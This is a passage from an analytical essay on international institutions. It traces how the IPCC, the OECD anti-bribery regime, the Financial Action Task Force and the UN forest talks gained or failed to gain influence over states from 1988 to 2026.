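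A cautious IPCC summary can have consequences years later. At the UN climate conference in December 2023, the presiding United Arab Emirates claimed there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (2025) explains that the claim relied partly on the IPCC's latest mitigation report, which mentioned such phase-outs only once.

### The first report and the climate convention

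In the first assessment, published in 1990, the science group predicted that without policy changes the world would probably warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Agrawala reports that, by most accounts, this finding did much to start the negotiations for the UN climate convention, which governments signed in 1992.

Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired those negotiations, said that governments would "definitely not" have reached the convention without the IPCC. He had led one of the panel's committees, so he was not a neutral witness. But he gave a specific reason: the panel had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate.

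At first the panel also had a small role in making policy, as its third working group discussed what a convention might contain. Brazil, Mexico and some other developing countries distrusted a process in which they had played little part, and they pressed the UN General Assembly to take over. In 1990 the Assembly set up a separate negotiating committee, which left the IPCC with the science. To gain developing countries' trust, the panel spent almost half of its annual budget on travel for their experts. The number of non-OECD countries at its full sessions rose from 14 in 1988 to 98 in 1995.

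The panel adopted formal procedures only after its first success. It had no common rules on peer review for the 1990 report. The science group organised a review similar to a journal's, while the group on policy responses had no review requirement. As the treaty talks advanced, American fossil-fuel lobbies such as the Global Climate Coalition began looking for weaknesses in the reports, and the panel needed a process that negotiators would trust. In June 1993 it adopted written rules that required two rounds of review and line-by-line approval of every summary.

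### The 1995 finding and Chapter 8

The second assessment contained the first official finding that people were probably already changing the climate. Delegates from major oil exporters objected to calling the human influence "appreciable". By the climate scientist Michael Mann's account, retold in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*, delegates debated the word for two days and settled on the weaker "discernible". The chief American negotiator, Tim Wirth, still cited the finding when he called for a legally binding treaty.

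The evidence was in Chapter 8 of the science report, and the American scientist Benjamin Santer had led the team that wrote the chapter. Santer revised it after governments approved the summary in Madrid in November 1995. In a *Wall Street Journal* article in June 1996, the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the team of removing sceptical passages after other scientists had accepted the text. Santer and his colleagues replied that they had made the changes in response to comments from governments and reviewers, as the rules required, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

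The authors had the better case. The panel's rules called for chapters to agree with the approved summary, and the published chapter did not hide the doubts. But the episode exposed a weakness, because authors largely decided for themselves what to do with criticism. The same problem arose in that assessment's chapter on the costs of climate change, which valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. In July 1995 governments refused to approve the report of the working group that produced it. In 1999 the panel added review editors, who check that authors have dealt properly with comments. Authors must now also list in writing any changes they make to a chapter to match the summary.

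### The Nobel Prize, the glacier error and the 2010 review

In 2007 the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, the former US vice-president. Its report on impacts that year contained a serious mistake, a statement that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035. The date came from an environmental group's report rather than from peer-reviewed research. The panel admitted the error in January 2010, two months after hackers published climate scientists' private emails and critics accused the scientists of suppressing opposing views.

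The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. In its August 2010 review, presented in the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*, the council found that the process had worked well overall, but that the glacier authors had not properly considered reviewers' doubts about the date. It recommended a stronger role for review editors, a conflict-of-interest policy, and an executive committee to act between full sessions. The panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, set up an executive committee and introduced a procedure for correcting errors. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* attributes several changes in the panel's procedures to these events.

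The panel tightened its rules in the early 1990s and again after 2009, once its reports had become important enough to attack. It could do so without asking any parliament to ratify the changes.

### The 1.5°C report and the world court

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they promised to try to limit warming to 1.5°C and asked the IPCC for a report on that goal. The panel published it in October 2018. It found that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030, and reach net zero around 2050, to meet the goal with little or no overshoot.

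Governments approved the summary line by line, but the United States asked the panel to record that approval did not mean it endorsed every finding. At the UN climate conference two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia, despite having approved the summary, opposed a text "welcoming" the report, since others could use it to demand stronger action.

The panel's findings later gained authority in court. The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what duties states have on climate change. In November 2024 the judges met privately with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other scientists, a step that Carbon Brief's *What the world court's landmark opinion means for climate change* calls unusual. The court unanimously adopted an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the judges accepted the IPCC's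 reports as the best available science and based their reasoning on them. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, traces one passage to a numbered statement in the panel's 2023 summary, which governments had approved line by line.

The opinion is not itself binding, and the duties it describes come from treaties and general international law. The IPCC supplied the facts, and these affect a state's duties, which depend partly on how much harm it could foresee. Governments help approve the IPCC's summaries, so they can hardly claim ignorance of them.

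### Facts without power over states

The IPCC cannot order a government to cut emissions, does not check whether governments keep their promises, and has never sought either power. Its reports avoid recommending particular policies. Agrawala cites Bert Bolin, the panel's first chair, as saying that it had deliberately avoided shaping research priorities because he believed that influence over research money would make it more political.

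The IPCC comes closest to making rules when it sets methods for counting national emissions. But the climate treaties, not the IPCC, require governments reporting under them to use these methods.

The main evidence that the panel changed policy is its influence on climate treaties. Its first report helped bring about the 1992 convention, and *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) reports that its findings contributed to the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement. Yet global greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 were 54 per cent above their 1990 level, according to the panel's 2022 report. The treaties it influenced were often weak, and the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* calls the outcome of the 1997 Kyoto agreement "wholly insufficient".

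Emissions might have grown faster without the panel, because its reports helped to justify national climate laws and targets. But cheaper solar power, economic crises and concerns about energy security also affected emissions, so it is hard to say how much difference the panel made. Agrawala judged in 1997 that it had raised and sustained concern about climate change but had done much less to shape how governments responded, and emissions since then give little reason to revise that judgement.

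### The American withdrawal and the missing timetable

The February 2025 session in Hangzhou was the first IPCC session that the United States missed, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Who Gets a Voice?* (2025). In January 2026, President Trump announced that the country would withdraw from the panel. The United States had been the panel's largest funder, and by the end of March Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) described the panel's budget as under significant pressure.

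The other governments, meanwhile, could not agree on when to publish the seventh assessment. The Paris Agreement provides for a "global stocktake" of climate action every five years, and the next one ends in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three main reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules that governments considered in October 2026. The last report would come out in September 2028 under the fastest schedule and in July 2029 under the slowest.

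Supporters of the slower schedule point out that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, and that scientists in poorer countries have less time and money for unpaid work. These difficulties are real, but many of the poorest countries want the faster schedule, and major fossil-fuel producers have an obvious interest in a stocktake without new findings on mitigation. Support for the slower schedule probably comes from both the practical difficulties and this interest.

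Governments took 17 to 23 months to settle the timetable in each of the previous three cycles, according to Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters*. This time they have argued since July 2023. Skea suspended the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, the sixth in a row to fail. The session also left the panel without an agreed budget for the rest of the cycle, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026).

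The session resumed online on 1 December. Three days later governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Skea had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the science group, called the panel's announcement that work could continue "optimistic" and even "misleading" because conditions were so difficult (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

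The panel decides by consensus, so a few governments can delay a report even if they cannot dictate its findings. They have more reason to delay a report when its findings would influence a negotiation.

### What the panel had gained by the end of 2026

Precise rules were the IPCC's largest gain, but they govern how it writes reports, not how states treat the climate. Governments let the authors assess the evidence but keep control of the outline, the timetable and the summary. The panel's permanent secretariat in Geneva is small and depends on voluntary contributions that governments can stop.

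The IPCC gained no power to create legal obligations, review compliance or penalise anyone. A government that ignores its findings may still face criticism from other governments or a lawsuit that uses the findings as evidence.

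## 1989–2026: Peer review of bribery and money-laundering laws

In 1989 an ad hoc working group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began work on companies that bribe foreign officials, and the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as lawful income. Both groups came to review members' laws and publish the results, which the IPCC has never done. The bribery rules became a treaty within ten years, while the Task Force still has no treaty.

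### The American law of 1977

In the mid-1970s investigators found that large American companies had paid foreign officials to win business. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which made such bribes a US crime even when paid abroad. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016), the bill passed easily, and the chairman of Gulf Oil, one of the companies in the scandals, supported it. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed it as unnecessary and unenforceable.

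No other country had such a law. German and French companies could deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes, and in 1988 Congress required the president to negotiate with the other OECD members. The mandate was part of the same trade act that encouraged the use of Section 301.

Governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. Exporting countries would all save money if none of their companies paid bribes, but a country that enforced a ban alone would lose contracts to the others.

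### A recommendation first, then a treaty

The OECD's first agreement on foreign bribery was a May 1994 recommendation that members take effective measures against it. The recommendation listed areas of law they might change, including criminal, tax and accounting law. Governments could accept it because it did not commit them to any particular change. It also gave the working group a reason to keep meeting. The group's experts compared national laws and worked out what a common ban would have to cover.

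Members went much further in a revised recommendation in May 1997, agreeing to make foreign bribery a crime, to put bills before their parliaments by April 1998 and to finish negotiating a treaty by the end of 1997. France and Germany favoured a treaty because it would bind all the competitors at once. American officials feared that treaty talks would become an excuse for delay, and the deadlines partly answered that concern. Governments signed the Anti-Bribery Convention in December 1997, and it took effect in February 1999.

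The treaty turned a political promise into a legal duty for each country to punish its own companies and citizens for bribes they pay abroad. Countries can do this in different ways if the results are comparable, a principle called functional equivalence. The treaty also made it easier for the United States to prosecute foreign companies, because their own governments had accepted the same rule. By 2017, foreign companies had paid seven of the ten largest penalties under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). American prosecutors could therefore enforce the law without disadvantaging only American exporters.

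Membership grew from an initial 18 countries to 47, including Ukraine, which is still joining the convention. China and India are still not members. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026), the 47 account for over two-thirds of world exports and almost 90 per cent of foreign direct investment.

The treaty is much less precise about enforcement. Brewster points out in *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* that anyone can check whether a country has passed the required law, but that the treaty does not specify how many investigators or prosecutors a government must provide. A government could pass an excellent law and never open a case, and other members would struggle to prove a breach.

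### How the reviews work

The OECD's Working Group on Bribery has used peer review to fill part of this gap. Experts from two other member countries, supported by the OECD secretariat, question the government under review and visit the country. They draft a report with recommendations, which the whole group discusses and adopts by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it. OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* notes that other decisions, such as admitting a new country, need full consensus.

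The reviews have become more demanding over four phases:

| Phase | Start | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1999 | Does the new law match the convention? |
| 2 | Early 2000s | Can the authorities apply the law in practice? |
| 3 | 2010 | Do they investigate and punish actual bribes? |
| 4 | 2016 | Has the country dealt with its own remaining weaknesses? |

Phase 3 reports discussed individual cases in detail. In the report on Australia, reviewers called it a serious concern that only one of the 28 cases received by the federal police had led to prosecutions. A follow-up on Italy found that the five-year time limit for cases against companies was too short. In one case, according to National Law Review, individuals still faced prosecution after the case against their company had expired.

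Governments must also report on what they have done since the review. When the group adopted Belgium's Phase 4 report in March 2025, it asked for a written progress report two years later, according to the OECD's *Public Summary Record* (2025). But the group cannot fine a country or suspend its trade benefits. Its former chair Drago Kos said in 2015 that a government that cares little about its international image might do little.

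### Britain from the BAE inquiry to the Bribery Act

Britain had ratified the convention, but it relied mainly on corruption laws passed between 1889 and 1916, which made it hard to convict a large company. In December 2006 its Serious Fraud Office dropped an inquiry into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, the country's largest defence company. The government said that Saudi Arabia might otherwise stop sharing intelligence about terrorism.

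The decision tested Article 5 of the convention, which forbids governments to let national economic interests or relations with another state influence a bribery case. British ministers argued that this ban did not cover national security. In July 2008 Britain's highest court ruled that the head of the Serious Fraud Office had acted lawfully.

The Working Group sent reviewers back to Britain and published an unusually harsh report in October 2008. The group criticised Britain for failing to replace its old laws and warned that business partners and development banks might examine British companies more closely as a result. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it took effect in July 2011. The Act made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery on its behalf, unless it could show it had adequate safeguards. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that a senior director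 knew about the bribe.

The review was one of several causes. Britain's law reform commission had been working on the subject since the 1990s, and the US Justice Department had opened its own BAE investigation. In 2010 BAE agreed to pay $400 million in the United States and £30 million in Britain, without admitting bribery. Peer review probably made further delay embarrassing and gave British reformers an outside authority to cite, but it did not lead Britain to reopen the Saudi inquiry.

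### Did American prosecutions lead others to act?

In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) tracked many countries over time to test whether American prosecutors' actions against foreign bribery influenced how those countries enforced their own bribery laws. Jurisdictions where the United States had intervened were twenty times more likely to enforce their own rules.

There are good reasons to expect such an effect. A US case can produce evidence that local prosecutors could not obtain, and a government may prefer to collect a fine itself rather than leave it to the United States. But local enforcement can also lead to US action. German police raided the engineering company Siemens in 2006, before American authorities opened the investigation that led to a record penalty two years later. American prosecutors may also find it easier to act where local authorities are already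 willing to help. And because few countries enforced their laws at all, a twentyfold increase could still leave enforcement rare. The study is good evidence that US action and local enforcement are correlated, but weaker evidence of how much of the correlation is due to American influence.

### A survey of foreign companies in Vietnam

More prosecutions do not necessarily mean fewer bribes. Bribery is also hard to measure, and a stricter law makes companies less willing to admit to it. In *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, Jensen and Malesky (2017) used a survey of foreign companies in Vietnam that let managers report bribes without admitting to them individually.

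The survey divided companies at random into two groups. One group saw a list of three harmless ways to speed up business registration, such as following the instructions on a website or hiring a local law firm. The other saw the same three and a fourth, paying an "informal charge". Managers reported only how many they had used. The first group reported 1.629 on average and the second 1.882. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the difference of 0.253 means that about 25 per cent of companies had paid a bribe.

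After Phase 3 began, the share of companies from convention countries that refused to answer an ordinary question about bribes rose from 26 to 33 per cent, but their refusal rate for the list question did not rise. If researchers had used only the ordinary question, they might have mistaken the additional refusals for a drop in bribery.

Jensen and Malesky then used surveys from 2010 to 2016 to compare companies that entered Vietnam before and after Phase 3 began in 2010. Before 2010, about 30 per cent of companies from convention countries paid bribes to register, compared with 21 per cent of other foreign companies. Afterwards, the share fell by eight percentage points among companies from convention countries and rose to nearly 27 per cent among the others. After adjusting for industry, company size and other differences, they estimated that Phase 3 lowered bribery by 19.3 points relative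 to companies from outside the convention.

Most of that figure comes from the growth of bribery among the outsiders, which the study treats as what would have happened to everyone without Phase 3. The results for countries with and without enforcement make this clearer:

| Company's home country | Change relative to outsiders | Change since before 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the convention | – | Up 14.4 points |
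| In the convention, no enforcement | Down 13.9 points | Almost none |
| In the convention, some enforcement | Down 22.5 points | Down about 8 points |

Jensen and Malesky conclude that companies from countries with weak enforcement stayed out of the general increase in bribery because they feared for their reputation, but that only the threat of punishment reduced bribery. A comparison of companies from four Asian economies supports the point about reputation. Japan and South Korea hardly enforced their laws, yet bribery by their companies fell by 21 points relative to bribery by Taiwanese and Singaporean companies.

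The evidence for the second part is weaker. The two convention groups in the table differ by about nine points, less than the standard error of either estimate (the usual measure of statistical uncertainty). British companies had one of the largest falls, from 45 to 24 per cent, but that figure comes from a small part of the sample.

The survey also missed bribes that companies paid through middlemen, because it treated hiring a local law or consulting firm as one of the harmless answers. A company that responded to the convention by letting a consultant pay would have appeared not to bribe. The study found no robust fall in kickbacks on government contracts, which are closer to the convention's main target than registration fees. It also cannot fully separate the effect of peer review from that of the rise in prosecutions in the same years. It does show that companies from convention countries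 changed their behaviour, at least in what they paid directly to register in Vietnam.

### Bribes by companies outside the convention

The increase among companies from outside the convention raised the possibility that they were paying the bribes that others had stopped paying. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of this "regulatory leakage". In their theory, when regulated companies leave corrupt markets or stop paying bribes, their unregulated competitors are more likely to win contracts, which makes bribery a better investment for them.

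Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) tested the theory worldwide in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*. They collected more than a thousand alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. They used only cases that someone outside the company's home country had discovered, so that countries with active prosecutors would not appear to have more corrupt companies.

Where companies from the two groups hardly competed, bribery by those under the stricter reviews fell sharply. Where they competed most, the increase in cases among companies outside the convention was nearly twice the decrease among the others. The convention may therefore have increased the total number of bribes in some markets. The paper is still a draft, and known cases are only a small part of actual bribery. But the findings fit the result from Vietnam, and they show the drawback of leaving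 large exporters such as China outside the convention.

### Tarullo's doubts and the enforcement record

In 2004 the legal scholar Daniel Tarullo doubted that a well-designed treaty could solve the prisoner's dilemma between governments. Even after agreeing on a common law, each government still had a reason to go easy on its own exporters. It could pass the law, take credit for it and leave prosecutions to other governments.

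The record at first supported him. By December 2012, fifteen years after governments signed the convention, only 13 members had convicted anyone of foreign bribery, according to Brewster. Three more had each brought one case that ended in acquittal. But new investigations rose from 80 in the four years before Phase 3 to 150 in the four years after it, though a few countries accounted for most of the activity. Denler (2023), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments*, still found that every member had passed a law but only a few did most of the enforcement.

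Global Anticorruption Blog's *Expansion of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* is more favourable, arguing that the convention proved more effective than even its supporters had predicted, mainly because of its rigorous reviews. Both assessments can be right. Peer review got laws passed almost everywhere and led some governments to use them, which is more than Tarullo's argument would suggest. But governments were still tempted to leave prosecution to others, and the system still depended heavily on the United States.

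### The American pause

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in most FCPA enforcement, saying that the law should serve American interests and competitiveness. The Justice Department effectively lifted the pause on 9 June with new guidelines directing prosecutors to focus on drug cartels, threats to national security, serious misconduct and bribes that harm identifiable American companies. According to Mondaq's *A Guide For Foreign Companies After FCPA Pause*, prosecutors must also consider whether foreign authorities are willing to prosecute the same conduct.

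This focus is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the convention. A prosecutor who prefers cases in which an American company lost business is considering the national economic interest, even though the law has not changed.

Enforcement fell but did not stop. According to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), the Justice Department settled with two companies in the second half of 2025, indicted a third and won two trials against individuals. The US securities regulator, which brings civil cases under the same law, opened no cases in 2025. McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* found one corporate case for 2026 on the department's list, last updated in July. The grain trader Scoular agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials, some of which had benefited people linked to cartels. In March the department declined to prosecute the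 French company Balt, which had reported itself. According to the summer edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), the department was also trying to drop some prominent older prosecutions.

Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause and staff cuts weakened American enforcement and leadership. In *The Startling Reversal of U.S. Global Anti-Corruption Policy*, Carothers (2026) agrees about the damage but sees some remaining sources of resilience at home and abroad. Safwat (2026) says in *Anticorruption Enforcement And The FCPA* that authorities in other countries are filling the gaps.

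There are some signs of this. In 2026 Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached its first settlement of a corporate prosecution in several years, and the EU adopted an anti-corruption directive. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) also reports the end of foreign-bribery investigations in Australia and Brazil, but these had been running for a long time, so their end is poor evidence of a response to the pause. Bribery cases often take a decade, so it will be years before anyone can tell whether other governments have replaced the American effort or relaxed along with it.

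### How the Financial Action Task Force gained force without a treaty

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force at its Paris summit in July 1989, and it began with 16 members. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, cites it as an example of how quickly governments can create a body when they start with what it needs to do. In April 1990 the Task Force published forty recommendations, asking governments to make money laundering a crime, to require banks to identify their customers and keep records, and to allow or require banks to report suspicious transactions. A 1996 revision made such reports mandatory.

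The recommendations were not legally binding, but members agreed to let one another check how they applied them. These mutual evaluations resemble the OECD's reviews, except that assessors also rate each country. Since 2013 they have rated countries on each of the forty recommendations and, separately, on eleven practical results, such as whether a country confiscates criminals' money. The ratings make it easy to compare countries and to decide which need more pressure.

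The Task Force first used that pressure on its own members. In September 1996 it publicly warned banks to take special care in dealings with Turkey, which had no money-laundering law, and Turkey passed one within two months. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria over anonymous savings accounts, and Austria agreed to abolish them.

The Financial Action Task Force then turned to non-members, publishing a list in June 2000 of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands. It eventually listed 23 and had removed them all by 2006, after they changed their laws or practices. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it also took on the financing of terrorism, which gave governments a stronger reason to support it.

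The present system of two public lists dates from 2010. A country with poor results first gets time to improve. If it does not, the Task Force agrees a plan with its government and puts the country on the "grey list" for closer monitoring. The country stays there until assessors confirm on a visit that it has carried out the plan. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, and the Task Force calls on all countries to apply extra checks or stronger measures to those on it. In October 2022 the Task Force added Myanmar to the black list, which already contained North Korea and Iran.

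Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. It works through market pressure, as the Basel capital rules do. A bank in London may decide that payments from a grey-listed country now need too much checking to be worth handling.

| Feature | OECD work on bribery | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | A treaty since 1999 | None of its own |
| Precise rules | Clear on the crime, vague on enforcement | Forty recommendations and a detailed rating method |
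| Delegated decisions | Members adopt the reports | Members adopt the ratings and lists |
| Staff and budget | The OECD's secretariat | A small secretariat housed at the OECD |
| Review of compliance | Published reports | Published reports with ratings |
| Consequences | Embarrassment and a risk of foreign prosecution | Public listing and costlier access to finance |

Countries came to face stronger consequences from the Task Force than from the bribery group, even though the treaty gave the bribery group the stronger legal obligation. One reason is that banks already have to judge the risk of dealing with a country, and the Task Force's lists give them a simple signal. An investor learns little about the risk of lending to an Australian company from an OECD report that criticises Australia's prosecutors.

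### What listing did

The political scientist Julia Morse studied when countries criminalized terrorist financing. She found that countries on the lists the Task Force has published since 2010 were more likely to change their laws, partly because banks and investors reacted to listing. Crippa and colleagues cite her work, alongside the Vietnam survey, as evidence that private companies respond to these international rules. But Morse measured changes in law, and a government can pass a law to get off a list and then make little use of it.

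A 2021 IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's GDP, or $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. The paper covered 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for.

That is a very large effect for a list without formal penalties, and the estimate may be too high. Countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that drive investors away, and no statistical method is certain to remove the effects of them all. But even a much smaller loss would give a finance minister good reason to comply.

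### Costs for poorer and non-member states

These costs fall mainly on countries that had little part in writing the rules. The Task Force has about 40 members, while more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, most of them through regional bodies that carry out their evaluations. A non-member can send comments through its regional body, but it can't veto a new recommendation or its own listing.

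Members can be listed too, as Iceland was in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But a rich country can more easily pay for the investigators, databases and bank inspections that keep it off the list. A small island state may have only a handful of officials to meet the same forty recommendations, and it may depend on one or two foreign banks for its payments abroad. If those banks leave, it can become harder for families to receive money from relatives overseas and for importers to pay suppliers. Some of these payments may then move to cash or unlicensed dealers, where money laundering is harder to detect.

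Some governments have also used rules against terrorist financing to restrict charities and political opponents. The Task Force has acknowledged this problem and the loss of banking services, and has revised its guidance on both.

In October 2024 the Financial Action Task Force changed how it selects countries for the process that can lead to listing, giving priority to its own members, high-income countries and those with larger financial sectors. The least developed countries normally enter the process only if they pose a significant risk, and they can have up to two years to make progress first.

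## 1990–2026: Forest talks that did not harden

At their Houston summit in July 1990, the leaders of the G7 called for two environmental agreements. One was a framework convention on climate change, which governments signed two years later. The other was what President Bush called "a global forest convention or agreement", according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. Governments have never begun formal negotiations on a forest treaty. Instead, they have created three successive UN forums and adopted a series of non-binding texts.

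### From a treaty to a statement of principles

According to India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention*, the idea of a forest treaty came from Ola Ullsten, a former Swedish prime minister who had reviewed an international plan to protect tropical forests and was appalled at how little it had done. The United States took up the idea. The White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Proposal for a Global Forest Convention* (1990) cited one estimate that the world was losing 27 million acres (11 million hectares) of tropical forest a year, and another of 40 to 50 million acres. President George H. W. Bush wanted a general treaty, similar to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, ready for signature by 1992. Such a treaty might have hardened as the ozone rules did.

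Developing countries opposed the plan at the first preparatory meeting for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Humphreys, who has written a history of the talks, finds that rich countries stressed the global effects of losing forests, while poorer ones cared mainly about their own environment and development. In March 1991 the second preparatory meeting decided to seek only a non-binding statement. Many developing countries distrusted even that, fearing that rich countries would use it to attach conditions to aid and trade.

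In the Forest Principles adopted at Rio, governments affirmed each state's right to use its forests according to its own development needs. They also said that other countries should share the costs of conservation, and that governments should avoid timber bans that broke international agreements. The text was thus clearest in protecting the freedom of countries with forests. In the Los Angeles Times article *Earth Summit's Forest Treaty Is Pruned Back*, William Mankin of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, said the text added nothing to the protection of forests, though he still thought the discussions had been worthwhile.

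European governments wanted to follow up on the text, and in July 1992 the British prime minister told Parliament that the European Community would propose an international process for reviewing the principles (Hansard, 1992). Such reviews later gave the OECD's bribery rules much of their force, but governments never created a comparable system for forests.

### More meetings and more texts

| Year | What governments added | What was still missing |
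|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The Forest Principles | Any legal duty |
| 1995–97 | The Intergovernmental Panel on Forests | Agreement on whether to negotiate a treaty |
| 1997–2000 | The Intergovernmental Forum on Forests | Agreement on the same question |
| 2000 | The UN Forum on Forests, with a secretariat in New York | Power to make binding rules or judge compliance |
| 2007 | A "non-legally binding instrument" on all types of forests | A fund to pay for it |
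| 2015 | A new name for the instrument and an extension of the whole arrangement to 2030 | Any change in legal force |
| 2017 | A strategic plan with six goals and 26 targets | Any duty on a particular country |

The two temporary bodies of the 1990s produced some 270 proposals for action. The UN Forum on Forests, which replaced them, is open to every UN member and has permanent staff. Its rules have become slightly more precise. One target is to increase the world's forest area by 3 per cent by 2030, but it applies to the world as a whole, so no single government can be shown to have missed it. The United Nations describes the goals and targets as "voluntary and universal".

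In 2024 the Forum's members promised urgent action to halt and reverse deforestation by 2030, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN talks. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Session of the UNFF* (2026) describes how, two years later, delegates proposed so many changes to four paragraphs that the text no longer fitted on the screen. Developing countries wanted to qualify action against deforestation with a reference to national circumstances, priorities and policies, which developed countries opposed. A small group failed to agree, so the officers running the session chose the compromises. In the final text, *Outcome of the twenty first session* (2026), the United Nations Forum on Forests "welcomes" and "encourages" countries' own initiatives.

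Only 48 countries, fewer than a quarter of the Forum's members, submitted voluntary progress reports for the latest cycle. Voluntary payments to its trust fund fell by 53 per cent in 2025, and the secretariat's regular budget fell by 15 per cent. One participant suggested that donors stayed away because they saw the Forum as "a talk shop". The United States, formerly a leading donor, spoke only once at the 2026 session, to object to an Iranian vice-chair.

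The world's forest area shrank by 40 million hectares between 2015 and 2025, an area somewhat larger than Germany. This net figure subtracts newly grown and planted forest from what was lost, so it cannot be compared directly with the tropical losses that the White House cited in 1990. It can also hide the loss of old forests that new trees do not replace. Over the same ten years, the world lost 16 million hectares of primary forest, which matters most for wildlife. Forest loss has slowed compared with a few years earlier, but the goal of ending it by 2030 is far off.

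### Why there was no treaty

The most common explanation is sovereignty. Malaysia, India and Brazil insisted that their forests were a national resource and resented demands from rich countries that had cleared much of their own land. But the main tropical forest countries strongly supported the climate and biodiversity treaties at Rio, which also concern what governments do at home. Both treaties offered poorer countries financial help, so the objection may have been partly about the terms. The United States was also a weak advocate for new obligations because it refused to sign the biodiversity treaty at the same summit.

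Davenport (2005), in *An Alternative Explanation for the Failure of the UNCED Forest Negotiations*, used interviews and documents from the time to argue that sovereignty was not the decisive obstacle. In her view, the United States could have changed its opponents' minds, but a treaty offered too little benefit at home to make the effort worthwhile. The argument depends on what would have happened if Washington had offered or threatened more, which nobody can test. It would explain why the United States proposed a treaty and led the talks but did not win over the countries that objected.

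By the late 1990s American officials opposed a treaty. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reported speculation that the US timber industry feared sanctions, but this does not establish the government's motives. The EU was now pressing for a convention, and the Netherlands, which has little commercial forest, spoke for it. Some environmental groups also opposed the European plan. Tony Juniper of Friends of the Earth said the EU wanted "a piece of paper to show off to the populations at home". In a thesis on the UN forest talks, Reischl finds that the EU's influence varied by issue. European support could keep a treaty under discussion but could not overcome the opposition of both the United States and Brazil.

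Money was a problem throughout. A country that leaves a forest standing gives up income from timber, cattle or soy, and developing countries wanted compensation. In 2007 the Forum's members promised to develop a voluntary financial mechanism and consider adopting it at their next session, but they have never created a global forest fund under the Forum. A network set up in 2015 helps countries find money elsewhere but does not pay for conservation on a large scale. The Forum's secretariat estimates that the world spent $84 billion on sustainable forest management in 2023 and needs to spend $300 billion a year.

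Agreement was also harder because much of the harm from deforestation is local. Clearing hillsides causes floods and erosion mostly in the country where it happens, so foreign governments had less reason to pay for a solution than they did with the ozone layer, where emissions anywhere harmed everyone. Deforestation also releases carbon and destroys species, which are global effects, but governments dealt with these through the climate and biodiversity treaties. That left less for a separate forest treaty to cover.

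No sponsor put effective pressure on the countries that objected, either. Austria tried on a small scale in 1992 with a law that required labels on tropical timber. Malaysia and its neighbours protested at GATT and threatened to boycott Austrian goods, and Austria dropped the requirement. A larger market such as the United States or the EU might have withstood the threat, but timber exports account for only a small part of tropical deforestation, and a ban on timber would not have stopped ranchers from burning forest to make pasture.

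A sponsor willing to pay could probably have answered many of the objections about sovereignty and cost, but none was willing, partly because the domestic benefits were weak. Sovereignty still mattered because it gave forest countries a principle to unite around and made any offer more expensive.

### Was the Forum meant to be empty?

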